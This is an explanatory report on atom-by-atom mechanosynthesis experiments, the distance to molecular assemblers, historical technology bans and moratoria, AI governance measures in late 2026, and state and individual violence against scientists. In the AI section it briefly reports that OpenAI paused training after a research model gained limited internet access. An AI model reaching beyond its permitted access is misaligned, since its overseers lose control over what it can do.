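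In their first demonstration, Barrera and colleagues removed single hydrogen atoms from the silicon. Their calculations explain why moving the probe caused the reaction. When the probe is farther away, the hydrogen atom stays in place because it would have to cross an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts, thousands of times the energy that heat typically provides at 4.4 K. As the probe moves closer, the barrier shrinks and finally disappears, and the atom moves to the carbon.

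Adding material is harder because the tool has to release what it carries. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) prepared a site by removing two hydrogen atoms from the silicon. They pressed the tool's carbon pair against the site, and the carbon stayed on the silicon when they pulled back. They placed nine pairs in the shape of an X. They also placed one pair on top of another, and the two pairs rearranged into a chain of four carbon atoms. The structures lasted for days or weeks at 4 K.

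Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same tool on bare silicon, with less success. It left its carbon behind only about half the time, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom every time and never left carbon behind. They used it to cut an L-shaped pattern by removing about ten atoms. When one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, they removed it.

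| Experiment | What the researchers did | Temperature | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrera and colleagues | Removed a hydrogen atom | 4.4 K | 27 of 28 |
| Cowie and colleagues | Placed one carbon pair | 4 K | 184 of 197 |
| Cowie and colleagues | Placed a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 |
| Cowie and colleagues | Extended one pair to four carbons | 4 K | 45 of 49 |
| Cowie and colleagues | Extended the other pair to four carbons | 4 K | 27 of 32 |
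| Blue and colleagues | Placed a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 |
| Blue and colleagues | Removed a silicon atom with the new tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 |
| Blue and colleagues | Removed a silicon atom with the new tool | 77 K | 100 of 100 |

All of these operations are slow. The researchers make an image after each small step towards the surface, and each image commonly takes a minute or more.

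Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article from a cryonics organisation that hopes to repair frozen patients with nanotechnology, concludes that fat and sticky fingers have turned out to be design problems rather than fundamental barriers. That is correct for these reactions. Whether the tool releases its load depends largely on which bond breaks first, and chemists can influence that by changing a single atom. The reactions also take place on dry surfaces in a vacuum, conditions in which Smalley doubted that precise chemistry was possible.

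His last objection has held up better. Researchers can still reliably perform only four operations, all on one kind of silicon surface: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, placing a carbon pair and extending that pair once. Two of these resemble steps in the tool set that Freitas and Merkle proposed, but nobody has yet shown that they work on diamond.

The experiments also show the risk of relying on calculation, the method Bostrom recommended. Cowie and colleagues estimated the strengths of the carbon's bonds to the tool and to the silicon, one of which must break when the tool pulls away. The bond to the tool was slightly stronger, at 5.200 electronvolts against 5.139, which suggests that the carbon should stay on the tool. However, it almost always went to the silicon. A fuller simulation did reproduce this result, but the 328 steps of the diamond tool set probably include other cases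 where the competing bonds are almost equally strong, and only experiments will show which bond breaks.

All the authors work or have worked for a company that holds or has applied for patents on the method, so it matters whether other laboratories can repeat the results. Some other laboratories have done similar work. For example, the US Department of Energy has described a project in which a stationary molecular tool pulls unwanted atoms off the moving tip of a microscope to sharpen it.

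### Proteins and DNA

In 1981, before he wrote about assemblers for the public, Drexler proposed a way to start without probe microscopes, which was to design proteins as the first molecular machines. His 2003 letters describe the later steps. Molecules would assemble themselves into simple machines in a liquid. Those machines would give chemists some control over where reactions happen, which they would use to build better machines, until they could make stiff ones that work without a liquid.

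A great advantage of this route is that a flask can hold an enormous number of molecular machines, all working at once. In 2013 David Leigh and colleagues at the University of Manchester built a molecule that imitates the ribosome. A ring moves along a molecular track, collects three amino acids in order and joins them into a chain. About a billion billion copies working in parallel made milligrams of product. But each machine needed about 12 hours to form a bond, while a bacterial ribosome forms about 20 a second.

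DNA works well for holding things in place. In 2006 Paul Rothemund of Caltech folded a long strand of viral DNA into flat shapes about 100 nanometres across, using roughly 200 short strands as staples. Each staple has its own position, so chemists can attach other molecules at chosen points about six nanometres apart. Since then, Friedrich Simmel and colleagues in Munich have built a DNA arm that an electric field turns within milliseconds. The arm can carry molecules or tiny metal particles.

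Six nanometres is more than 20 times the distance between neighbouring sites on diamond. The materials are also soft, since a typical protein is a few hundred times less stiff than diamond. An arm 300 times less stiff than one of 10 newtons per metre would wobble about 17 times as much at room temperature, by about 0.35 nanometres. That is more than the distance between sites, so the arm could not reliably hit the right one.

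Living cells avoid this problem by holding the reacting molecules in a closely fitting pocket, which guides the reaction better than a long arm would, but each pocket suits only certain molecules. A protein machine that could build many different things would need many pockets, or a way to make stiffer parts. Nobody has yet used protein or DNA machines to build the rigid machinery that Drexler's later steps require.

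### What AI has added

For decades, the main obstacle on the protein route was that chemists could not predict how a new protein would fold. AlphaFold has largely solved that problem, and since 2023 programs such as RFdiffusion, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, have designed new proteins to specification. In 2025 Baker's group reported enzymes, designed from scratch, that break a chemical bond in several steps, as natural enzymes do. The laboratory had earlier designed proteins that fit together like an axle and a wheel. This device is not yet a motor, because no fuel drives the wheel and heat moves it at random in either direction.

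AI has also begun to operate microscopes. In 2020 German researchers used trial and error to train a program to lift single molecules off a surface, although the molecules sometimes slipped unpredictably from the microscope's tip. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that moves individual molecules to build materials. Programs like these could work day and night and learn to recognise and correct failed operations.

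AI will probably help mechanosynthesis less than it has helped protein design, at least at first, because it has much less data to learn from. AlphaFold's developers trained it on well over 100,000 protein structures that biologists had measured over half a century. Cowie and colleagues based their four success rates for placing and extending carbon on 351 operations. Simulations can supply more examples, but those examples will contain the errors in the underlying calculations. Faster experiments would let researchers build more and give AI better data.

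### How far the best result is from an assembler

In 2004 Freitas and Merkle suggested that the first assembler might arrive between 2015 and 2019. They noted that 45 years had passed between the first hand-operated machine that could copy itself and the first automatic one. They then counted 45 years from the early 1970s, when biologists first put living cells together from parts. The analogy was loose, and experimenters are still working on single reactions.

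The largest carbon pattern that Cowie and colleagues made contains 18 atoms. Merkle's positioning arm would contain a few million, and the designs for a complete diamond-building assembler have hundreds of millions or billions. If a probe added two carbon atoms every minute without a break or a mistake, it would need about three years to place three million atoms and 190 years to build a complete assembler of 200 million atoms. Drexler's rate of a million operations a second is 60 million times as fast.

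Mistakes are a bigger problem than time. Each step in building a pair of four-carbon chains usually works, but the chance that all four succeed is about 70 per cent. The best success rate for placing carbon was 97 per cent per step, and at that rate a series of 100 steps would succeed only 5 per cent of the time. The arm would take about 1.5 million steps, so the operator would have to find and repair some 45,000 errors. Even the perfect record for removing silicon at 77 K is limited evidence, because a tool that fails 3 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure. To show that a tool fails less than once in a million operations, researchers would need about three million successes in a row.

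Better tools and automatic correction could improve these figures a great deal, and nothing in the experiments suggests a physical limit close to the present ones. But an assembler also has to do things that no one has attempted in an experiment. It has to build solid three-dimensional parts, some of which have to move. It has to reload its tools, whereas the Ottawa researchers move to a fresh molecule after each transfer. To become cheap, it has to copy itself, including its tools. Chemists in Ottawa still make the tool molecules in ordinary glassware and etch the silicon probes with hot potassium hydroxide solution.

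## Bans, moratoria and regulation

Relinquishment is a decision by a society, or by all societies, not to develop a technology it could develop. Most regulation is much less restrictive. A law that requires companies to test new drugs before selling them makes the drugs arrive later and cost more, but lawmakers still expect some to reach the market. A moratorium stops work for a set time or until researchers meet some condition.

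Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, made similar distinctions for AI. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists three ways to slow the field. Funders could spend less on all of it, researchers could move from riskier projects to safer ones, or researchers could halt one category of work until they were confident it was safe. Only the halt resembles a ban, and it would become permanent if the work never became safe.

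Regulation can have nearly the same effect as a ban if it raises costs so much that hardly anyone builds the technology, as critics say has happened with nuclear power. A ban may also forbid only the use of a technology and still allow research, so scientists can keep learning how to build it.

### Joy's proposal

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for relinquishment in his *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000). He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were dangerous in a new way because their products might copy themselves. He warned that a laboratory accident with self-copying assemblers might destroy the living world.

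Joy read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s but stopped worrying because physicists told him that nanotechnology might not work. In 1999 he heard that electronic circuits made of single molecules had become practical. He now thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, and he began to call for limits. Few people campaign against a technology they think is impossible, so demand for a ban tends to grow as the technology comes closer.

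Joy also considered Drexler's proposed defence, a shield of nanomachines that would protect the biosphere as an immune system protects a body. He objected that such a shield might attack the biosphere itself. The only realistic alternative he saw was "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous", which meant giving up some kinds of knowledge as well as some kinds of weapon.

Joy modeled his proposal on the abandonment of biological weapons. The United States had stopped developing them without waiting for other countries, because it expected that rogue states and terrorists could easily copy whatever it created at great expense. International conventions against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy admitted that the new technologies would be harder to police than nuclear weapons. Nuclear tests release radioactivity that inspectors can measure,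 and governments could keep weapons research in national laboratories, but companies would develop nanotechnology and robotics for profit, often using the same equipment for harmless and dangerous work. Joy therefore wanted inspections of laboratories and computer networks, new protection for trade secrets, and a code of ethics under which scientists would report violations.

Biological weapons are a less encouraging precedent than Joy suggested. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect on 26 March 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The Soviet Union had joined it, but secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years afterwards. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the real cause only in 1992. The convention had no inspectors,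 so countries that suspected a breach could not prove it.

### The objections to relinquishment

The most common objection to bans, which Vinge had already raised, is that rivals will continue the work. Ray Kurzweil replied to Joy along similar lines in *Promise and Peril* (2000), calling the developments inevitable and recommending ethical guidelines and oversight instead of relinquishment. The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, dismissed global relinquishment as obviously unrealistic.

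Grace attributes a stronger version of this objection, specific to AI, to the blogger Scott Alexander. People who worry about AI have the most influence over American companies, especially the more careful ones. If they persuade only those companies to slow down, less careful developers will take the lead, so a partial ban could be worse than none.

Joy's essay uses the Baruch Plan to show how hard it is to bring rivals into an agreement. The United States proposed the plan to the United Nations in 1946. It would have given an international agency control of dangerous nuclear work, but the UN never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

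Critics also expect banned work to go underground, where nobody checks its safety. Joy conceded that ideas are harder to contain than uranium because anyone can copy them. But secret projects can't recruit openly, raise money from ordinary investors or publish their results, and some are too large to hide. A biologist can edit genes in a small laboratory, but the largest AI data centre in September 2026 had, by Epoch AI's estimate, 946 megawatts of computing equipment, roughly the output of a large power station.

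A ban also deprives people of the technology's benefits. Grace's example is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Nobody knows how many people an earlier vaccine would have saved, but even a modestly effective one could have saved a great many over 30 years. Losing such benefits can make a ban unwise without making it impossible, but it does affect how long the ban lasts, because everyone who expects to benefit has a reason to oppose it.

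### Bostrom's four challenges

Bostrom considered whether humanity might stop short of radical change because it decided to. He thought that anyone who predicts this has to explain four things:

- how enough people become unwilling to continue, when research and innovation seem so hard to stop
- how the decision takes effect everywhere, so that no country or underground movement can carry on
- how the policy survives, even for tens of thousands of years
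- how all this comes about without causes that would themselves transform humanity.

A government might enforce a ban by controlling people's minds or by watching everyone all the time. Life under such a government could differ so much from life today that the human condition would have changed radically even without the banned technology. The inspections of laboratories and networks that Joy proposed would be a small step in that direction, and he expected people to resist the loss of privacy.

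A global ban is hard to make permanent because small risks of failure add up across countries and years. Suppose 20 countries could build a banned technology, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the ban in any year. The chance that at least one breaks it is then 18 per cent a year, and the ban will probably fail within four years. If a single world authority enforced the ban and had the same 1 per cent chance of giving it up each year, the ban would have an even chance of lasting 69 years. For an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, the yearly risk would have to be below about 1 in 14,000.

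Real countries do not decide independently. One breach may start a race, or the punishment for it may deter others. A ban on an ordinary product can still work despite a few violations, but a single machine that copies or improves itself might defeat the purpose of a ban.

Bostrom's challenges apply to halting a technology permanently. Delaying it by 20 years requires much less, so a ban that can't stop a technology permanently may still delay it that long. The best evidence comes from bans that governments or scientists have tried.

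| Case | What the restriction covered | Duration | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Two kinds of experiment | July 1974 to February 1975 | None |
| Human reproductive cloning | Creating a cloned baby | Since the late 1990s | Claims without evidence |
| Heritable gene editing | Pregnancies with edited embryos | Decades in some countries | Three children in China |
| Firearms in Tokugawa Japan | Manufacture, ownership and use, with many exceptions | 1600s to 1800s | Many unregistered guns |
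| Mirror life | Creating mirror-image organisms | Warning issued in 2024 | None, but nobody can do it yet |

### The recombinant DNA pause

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues reported joining the genes of a monkey virus to genes from a gut bacterium. Other researchers soon found ways to use bacteria to copy DNA from almost any organism, and some feared this work might create new diseases.

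On 26 July 1974, *Science* published a letter in which Berg and ten other scientists called for a pause in two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes the first as giving bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins, and the second as combining DNA that copies itself with DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause.

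In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers, officials and journalists. They decided to end a seven-month pause on some recombinant DNA experiments and let the research continue under strict guidelines. Governments soon issued detailed rules.

Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, explained why the Asilomar conference worked. The public trusted the scientists who raised the alarm because they wanted to do the experiments themselves. The scientists also settled the matter before lasting opposition could form. The attendees wanted the science to move forward and preferred to write the rules before someone else did. Berg doubted that the same approach would work for later disputes, which involve commercial interests and deep ethical and religious disagreements.

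Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for a short pause but not for relinquishment. The researchers agreed to stop because they expected to start again. Their fears also turned out to be exaggerated, which a permanent ban would have prevented them from finding out. By 2004, Berg wrote, scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health.

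### Cloning and gene editing

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many governments then banned human reproductive cloning, the creation of a baby with the same genes as an existing person. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty against it for signature in 1998. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against all forms of human cloning, but only 84 countries voted for it. The United States has never passed a federal law against reproductive cloning.

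Despite these gaps, nobody has shown that a cloned human exists. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement, said in December 2002 that one had been born, but it never produced evidence. From the start, almost nobody was willing to clone a human, and a clone offers little to an army or a company, so there was no strong demand to overcome.

Technical difficulty has also helped the ban on human cloning hold. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. When Chinese scientists cloned macaque monkeys in 2018, they implanted 79 embryos in 21 females and obtained two healthy babies. Few parents or doctors would accept those odds for a human child. If cloning became safe, the ban would be harder to maintain.

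In 2013 researchers in Oregon made cloned human embryos and took stem cells from them. The ban on reproductive cloning has kept scientists from cloning a baby, but they have learned most of what they would need to try. The ban is therefore weak evidence against Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which is only about obtaining a capability.

Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting person can pass on to their children. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. Scientists around the world condemned the work, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

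The breach strengthened the restriction. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including two pioneers of the editing method, called for a global moratorium. A 2020 survey of national policies by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that, of 96 countries with relevant rules, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none explicitly permitted it. Grace considers the restriction notable because it arose without explicit coordination between countries, even though genetic improvements might make a country more competitive.

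But those gains would take decades, because an edited child takes about 20 years to grow up, and rivals would have time to respond to a government that broke the ban. An AI developer, by contrast, can benefit from a better model within weeks. Commercial interest in gene editing has begun to return. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised nearly $30 million to study whether editing embryos could be safe.

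### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Advocates of restraint often cite Japan as a country that gave up a powerful weapon for more than two centuries. The story comes largely from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, an American professor of English. By the late sixteenth century, Japanese armies used guns in large numbers. Perrin claimed that after 1637 the country almost entirely abandoned them and returned to the sword. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas still lists a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of the time.

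Japanese historians reject this account. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) cites records from individual domains, the territories of local lords. Villagers in major parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In Matsumoto in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000, while the domain's warriors had 200.

The shoguns regulated guns, but the technology stayed in use. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how the shoguns limited manufacture to approved workshops and required licences to use guns for hunting or scaring animals away from crops. Orders fell and many gunsmiths left the trade, but an estimated 150,000 to 200,000 guns remained in circulation, and villagers secretly bought others.

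However, there was very little innovation in guns. Overregulation was one cause, and peace was another. The shoguns had defeated their rivals at home and kept out of foreign wars, so nobody had much to gain from a better weapon. This fits one part of Perrin's story, that military technology can stand still when competition stops. But the neglect lasted only until a powerful rival threatened Japan. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese lords hurried to buy and make modern guns.

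### Mirror life

Many molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth uses mostly left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape the defences of people, animals and plants. Predators that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it.

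CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria in December 2024. One of them, the biologist Kate Adamala, had abandoned her own attempt to build a mirror cell. The danger resembles the one Joy feared from assemblers, since a mirror bacterium would be a molecular machine that copied itself and had few natural enemies.

Mirror life is the clearest case here of an attempt to stop a technology before it exists. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create it in 10 to 30 years. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes scientists' campaign to ban or heavily restrict the research. Conditions for such limits are unusually favourable because no company depends on mirror organisms for its income, and a weapon that might kill everyone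 has little military value.

People who agree that mirror life should be prevented have still not settled where research should stop. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that prevention is proving harder than it sounds. Individual mirror molecules cannot reproduce and could make useful medicines, partly because the body breaks them down slowly. But each tool for making larger mirror molecules also brings a mirror cell closer. If only the final step were banned, it would still get easier every year, but banning the earlier steps would sacrifice useful medicines. Nobody can yet tell whether efforts at prevention have worked, because mirror life would so far have been too hard to build anyway.

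### How often societies decline valuable technologies

Grace argued that these cases belong to a much larger pattern. In her view, people do not pursue most possible technologies, though many imagine technology as a path the world is bound to follow. Her examples of valuable technologies slowed by concerns about safety or ethics include geoengineering, some medical research and new recreational drugs.

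She also argued that people could slow AI without terrorism or a world government. Researchers can refuse to work on a project, funders can move their money and companies can agree on precautions. Social disapproval can coordinate millions of people without a treaty. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, for example, even though many people find them attractive.

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts made detailed studies of nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises the results. Geoengineering could cool the planet by spraying particles that reflect sunlight. It might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but scientists and campaigners have prevented even small experiments. Challenge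 trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first one took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

These cases show how a restriction can sustain itself. Opponents of geoengineering experiments object that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but showing this would require the experiments they oppose. Review boards face blame if a trial they approve harms someone, but hardly any if people die because they refused one, so they have a strong incentive to refuse.

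A taboo can also disappear quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on discussing geoengineering, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years. Small scientific communities can hold a field back, but sometimes only while their leading members agree.

The main reply to Grace is that few of these technologies offered their developers as much to gain as AI does. AI Impacts accepts much of this, and says the biggest reason to doubt its own cases is uncertainty about who would have profited. A country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with every other country. A company that released a vaccine a month earlier would save many lives but might not earn much more. But AI companies can charge for what they build, and governments can use it in weapons and intelligence work.

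Nuclear weapons are a better comparison, because they gave their owners an enormous military advantage. Maas reports that governments started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. But the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all built the bomb. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under pressure from the United States, which also protected them. Strong countries have therefore restrained weaker ones without giving up their own nuclear weapons.

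Grace answered that incentives depend on what people believe. If a machine would probably destroy whoever built it, nobody has a selfish reason to build it, and giving it up requires only that everyone understand the danger. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the people in charge will see superintelligence as a weapon they might control or as a threat to themselves. She also argued that a delay can be worthwhile even if it is temporary.

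Maas listed features that seem to have made restraint easier in the past. They include a long development path with an uncertain reward and no profitable products on the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. He found them weak or absent in AI. Molecular assemblers fit the list much better. They may need decades more work, few laboratories are trying to build them, and the steps so far have produced little that anyone can sell. A ban on assemblers would therefore be easier to establish than a ban on AI, though there would be less work for it to stop. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists nanotechnology as a possible case of people forgoing a technology despite incentives to pursue it, but its researchers had not investigated the case.

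### Where AI stands in late 2026

By early December 2026, governments and companies had adopted or proposed many limits on AI. Most regulate how companies build or sell AI, and only a few could stop its development.

| Measure | Force | Could it halt development? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law | No, but it can keep some products off the European market |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No |
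| OpenAI's training pauses | One company's decision | Yes, but only at that company and for days or weeks |
| Altman–Brockman limits | Proposal | Yes, if every leading developer joined |
| Prohibition on superintelligence | Public appeal | Yes, if the leading powers enforced it |
| UN framework | Request to governments | Only if it included a ban that those powers accepted |

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. It bans a few uses outright, including, since 2 December, apps that create fake nude pictures. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses such as hiring. An amendment in July postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*. The Act exempts military AI and AI built solely for scientific research. A company might release a model later in Europe because of the Act, but it could continue to train better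 ones.

President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The title is misleading because the administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence". Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors may find problems that a company would rather ignore, but the commitments are voluntary, so a company can abandon them.

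In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a method that trains AI by rewarding success. It then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can now stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A developer can therefore stop quickly if it wants to, but it is harder to keep every developer stopped, and these pauses did not bind OpenAI's competitors.

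On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The plan amounts to a series of conditional moratoria, and AI could never advance past the next limit if nobody could provide the safeguards.

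The plan needs a measure of ability that all developers accept. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but warned that perplexity doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected that limiting it would lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

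In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It has no legal force, but a treaty with the same terms would stop development until both conditions were met.

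On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a broader request, asking countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. Such a framework need not include a ban, and he cannot impose one. International agreement was still limited. Six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security two weeks earlier, but neither the United States nor China signed it. Its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" but set no common limits on risk.

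If both countries did agree to a ban, they could enforce it at first by limiting how much computing power anyone may use to train a model. Advanced chips come from a few manufacturers, and the largest data centres are easy to find. Inspectors would still need to know what the chips were being used for. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

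A limit on computing power would also become less effective over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months, because researchers kept finding better methods. If that continued for ten years, the computing power needed would fall about 33,000-fold, and a project that now needs $1 billion worth of computing would need about $30,000 worth, even if chips became no cheaper. A ban on large training runs would slow the search for better methods, since researchers test many of them in large runs. To stop the search altogether, governments would have to restrict research done on ordinary computers, which would require much closer surveillance than inspecting data centres.

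## Violence against inventors and researchers

Broderick imagined states killing people who built assemblers. Individuals and small groups have also attacked scientists and engineers whose work they hated. A state can keep up a campaign for years and shield its agents from arrest, whereas a lone bomber usually ends up in prison. Most opponents of AI and nanotechnology have never hurt or threatened anyone.

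Attackers could slow a field by killing people with rare skills. The delay would last until others learned to do the same work, which may take years, or less time if the victims wrote down what they knew. Fear can have a wider effect, because one attack may persuade many people to leave the field or never join it. Those who stay may stop publishing and avoid colleagues elsewhere, so they may repeat mistakes that others could have warned them about. Guards and secure buildings also cost money that could have paid for research.

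A delay after an attack does not prove that the attack caused it. The project may already have been failing, or sanctions and lack of money may have slowed it at the same time.

### States that turned on their own scientists

Stalin's government came closest to what Broderick described. In the 1930s the Soviet Union had some of the world's leading geneticists. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who denied that genes existed, won Stalin's favour by promising bigger harvests. In 1940 the police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's most famous plant geneticist, and he died in prison in 1943. In 1948 the government made Lysenko's theory official doctrine. Institutes dismissed geneticists and closed their laboratories, and schools stopped teaching the subject. Genetics recovered only after Lysenko's protector, Nikita Khrushchev, fell from power in 1964.

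Terror and an official ban together stopped most genetics research in the Soviet Union for about 16 years. The campaign did not stop genetics in other countries, where researchers made rapid progress. James Watson and Francis Crick, for example, worked out the structure of DNA in Britain in 1953. The difficulty of the science therefore cannot explain the Soviet gap.

Soviet rocketry recovered sooner, because the government wanted rockets. In 1938 the state shot two leaders of its main rocket institute and sent the engineer Sergei Korolev to a labour camp. It later put him back to work, and in 1957 his team launched the first artificial satellite. The purge probably delayed Soviet rocketry by some years, but nobody can say how many.

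### Attacks on another country's programme

In July 1962 Egypt tested rockets that its president said could hit any target south of Beirut, which includes all of Israel. West German engineers had done much of the design. Israeli agents sent the engineers bombs, one of which killed five workers at an Egyptian rocket factory. The agents also tried to shoot a specialist in guidance systems. Heinz Krug, whose Munich company supplied the project, disappeared that September. The journalist Ronen Bergman concluded in *Rise and Kill First* (2018) that Israeli agents had abducted and killed him.

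The campaign became a scandal in March 1963, when Swiss police arrested two men for threatening an engineer's daughter. The head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, resigned. Israel then relied more on diplomacy, and West Germany helped the engineers find jobs at home. Most left Egypt over the next few years, and the project ended without a usable missile.

Violence probably hastened the engineers' departure, but the rockets had never had a working guidance system, and Egypt was short of money. Better-paid work in Germany would have tempted some of them anyway. The halt also affected only one project. Egypt obtained Scud missiles from the Soviet Union in 1973, an example of Bostrom's point that a country that fails to get a capability by one route may get it by another.

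Better measurements exist for Iran's nuclear programme. Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed four Iranian scientists and engineers and wounded a fifth. Iran blamed Israel, which did not admit responsibility. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted about 8,600 installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in early 2010 and about 19,000 in late 2013. The number might have risen faster without the killings, but sanctions and a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges also slowed the work. Iran's lack of a bomb is weak evidence that the killings worked, because American intelligence agencies believed that Iran had stopped its organised work on nuclear weapons in 2003.

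In November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led that earlier work. Within days Iran's parliament passed a law that required uranium enrichment to 20 per cent and threatened to restrict inspections. By April 2021, after sabotage at its main enrichment plant, Iran was enriching to 60 per cent. Weapons usually need about 90 per cent, but most of the enrichment effort comes before 60. The killing may have removed an expert, but it also strengthened the politicians who wanted to go faster.

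Israel killed at least 14 more nuclear scientists in June 2025, during a 12-day war in which Israel and the United States also bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Estimates of the resulting delay to Iran's nuclear program differed widely.

| Who made the estimate | What it covered | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's ambassador to France | Killings of scientists | A number of years |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked early assessment | American bombing | A few months |
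| US Department of Defense, in July 2025 | American bombing | One to two years |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | The whole attack | Some enrichment possible within months |

Only Grossi spoke for an organisation outside the governments that carried out the attacks, and he was describing enrichment, just one part of making a weapon. Nobody outside those governments has convincingly estimated the effect of the killings alone. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who specialises in nuclear proliferation, told the Associated Press that the blueprints would survive and that the next generation of PhDs could work from them.

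### Machine-breaking in Britain

The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines between 1811 and 1816 because they blamed the machines for falling wages and shoddy goods. The machines had already been invented, so the Luddites could only slow their adoption. A few Luddites also killed a mill owner. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made frame-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 it hanged 17 men at York.

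Machines for finishing woollen cloth spread in Yorkshire even though the Luddites attacked them. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the historian E. P. Thompson cited figures showing that between 1806 and 1817 the number of gig mills there, which raise the surface of the cloth, rose from 5 to 72, and the number of mechanical shears, which trim it, rose from 100 to 1,462. If the attacks delayed adoption, the delay was too short to show in figures eleven years apart.

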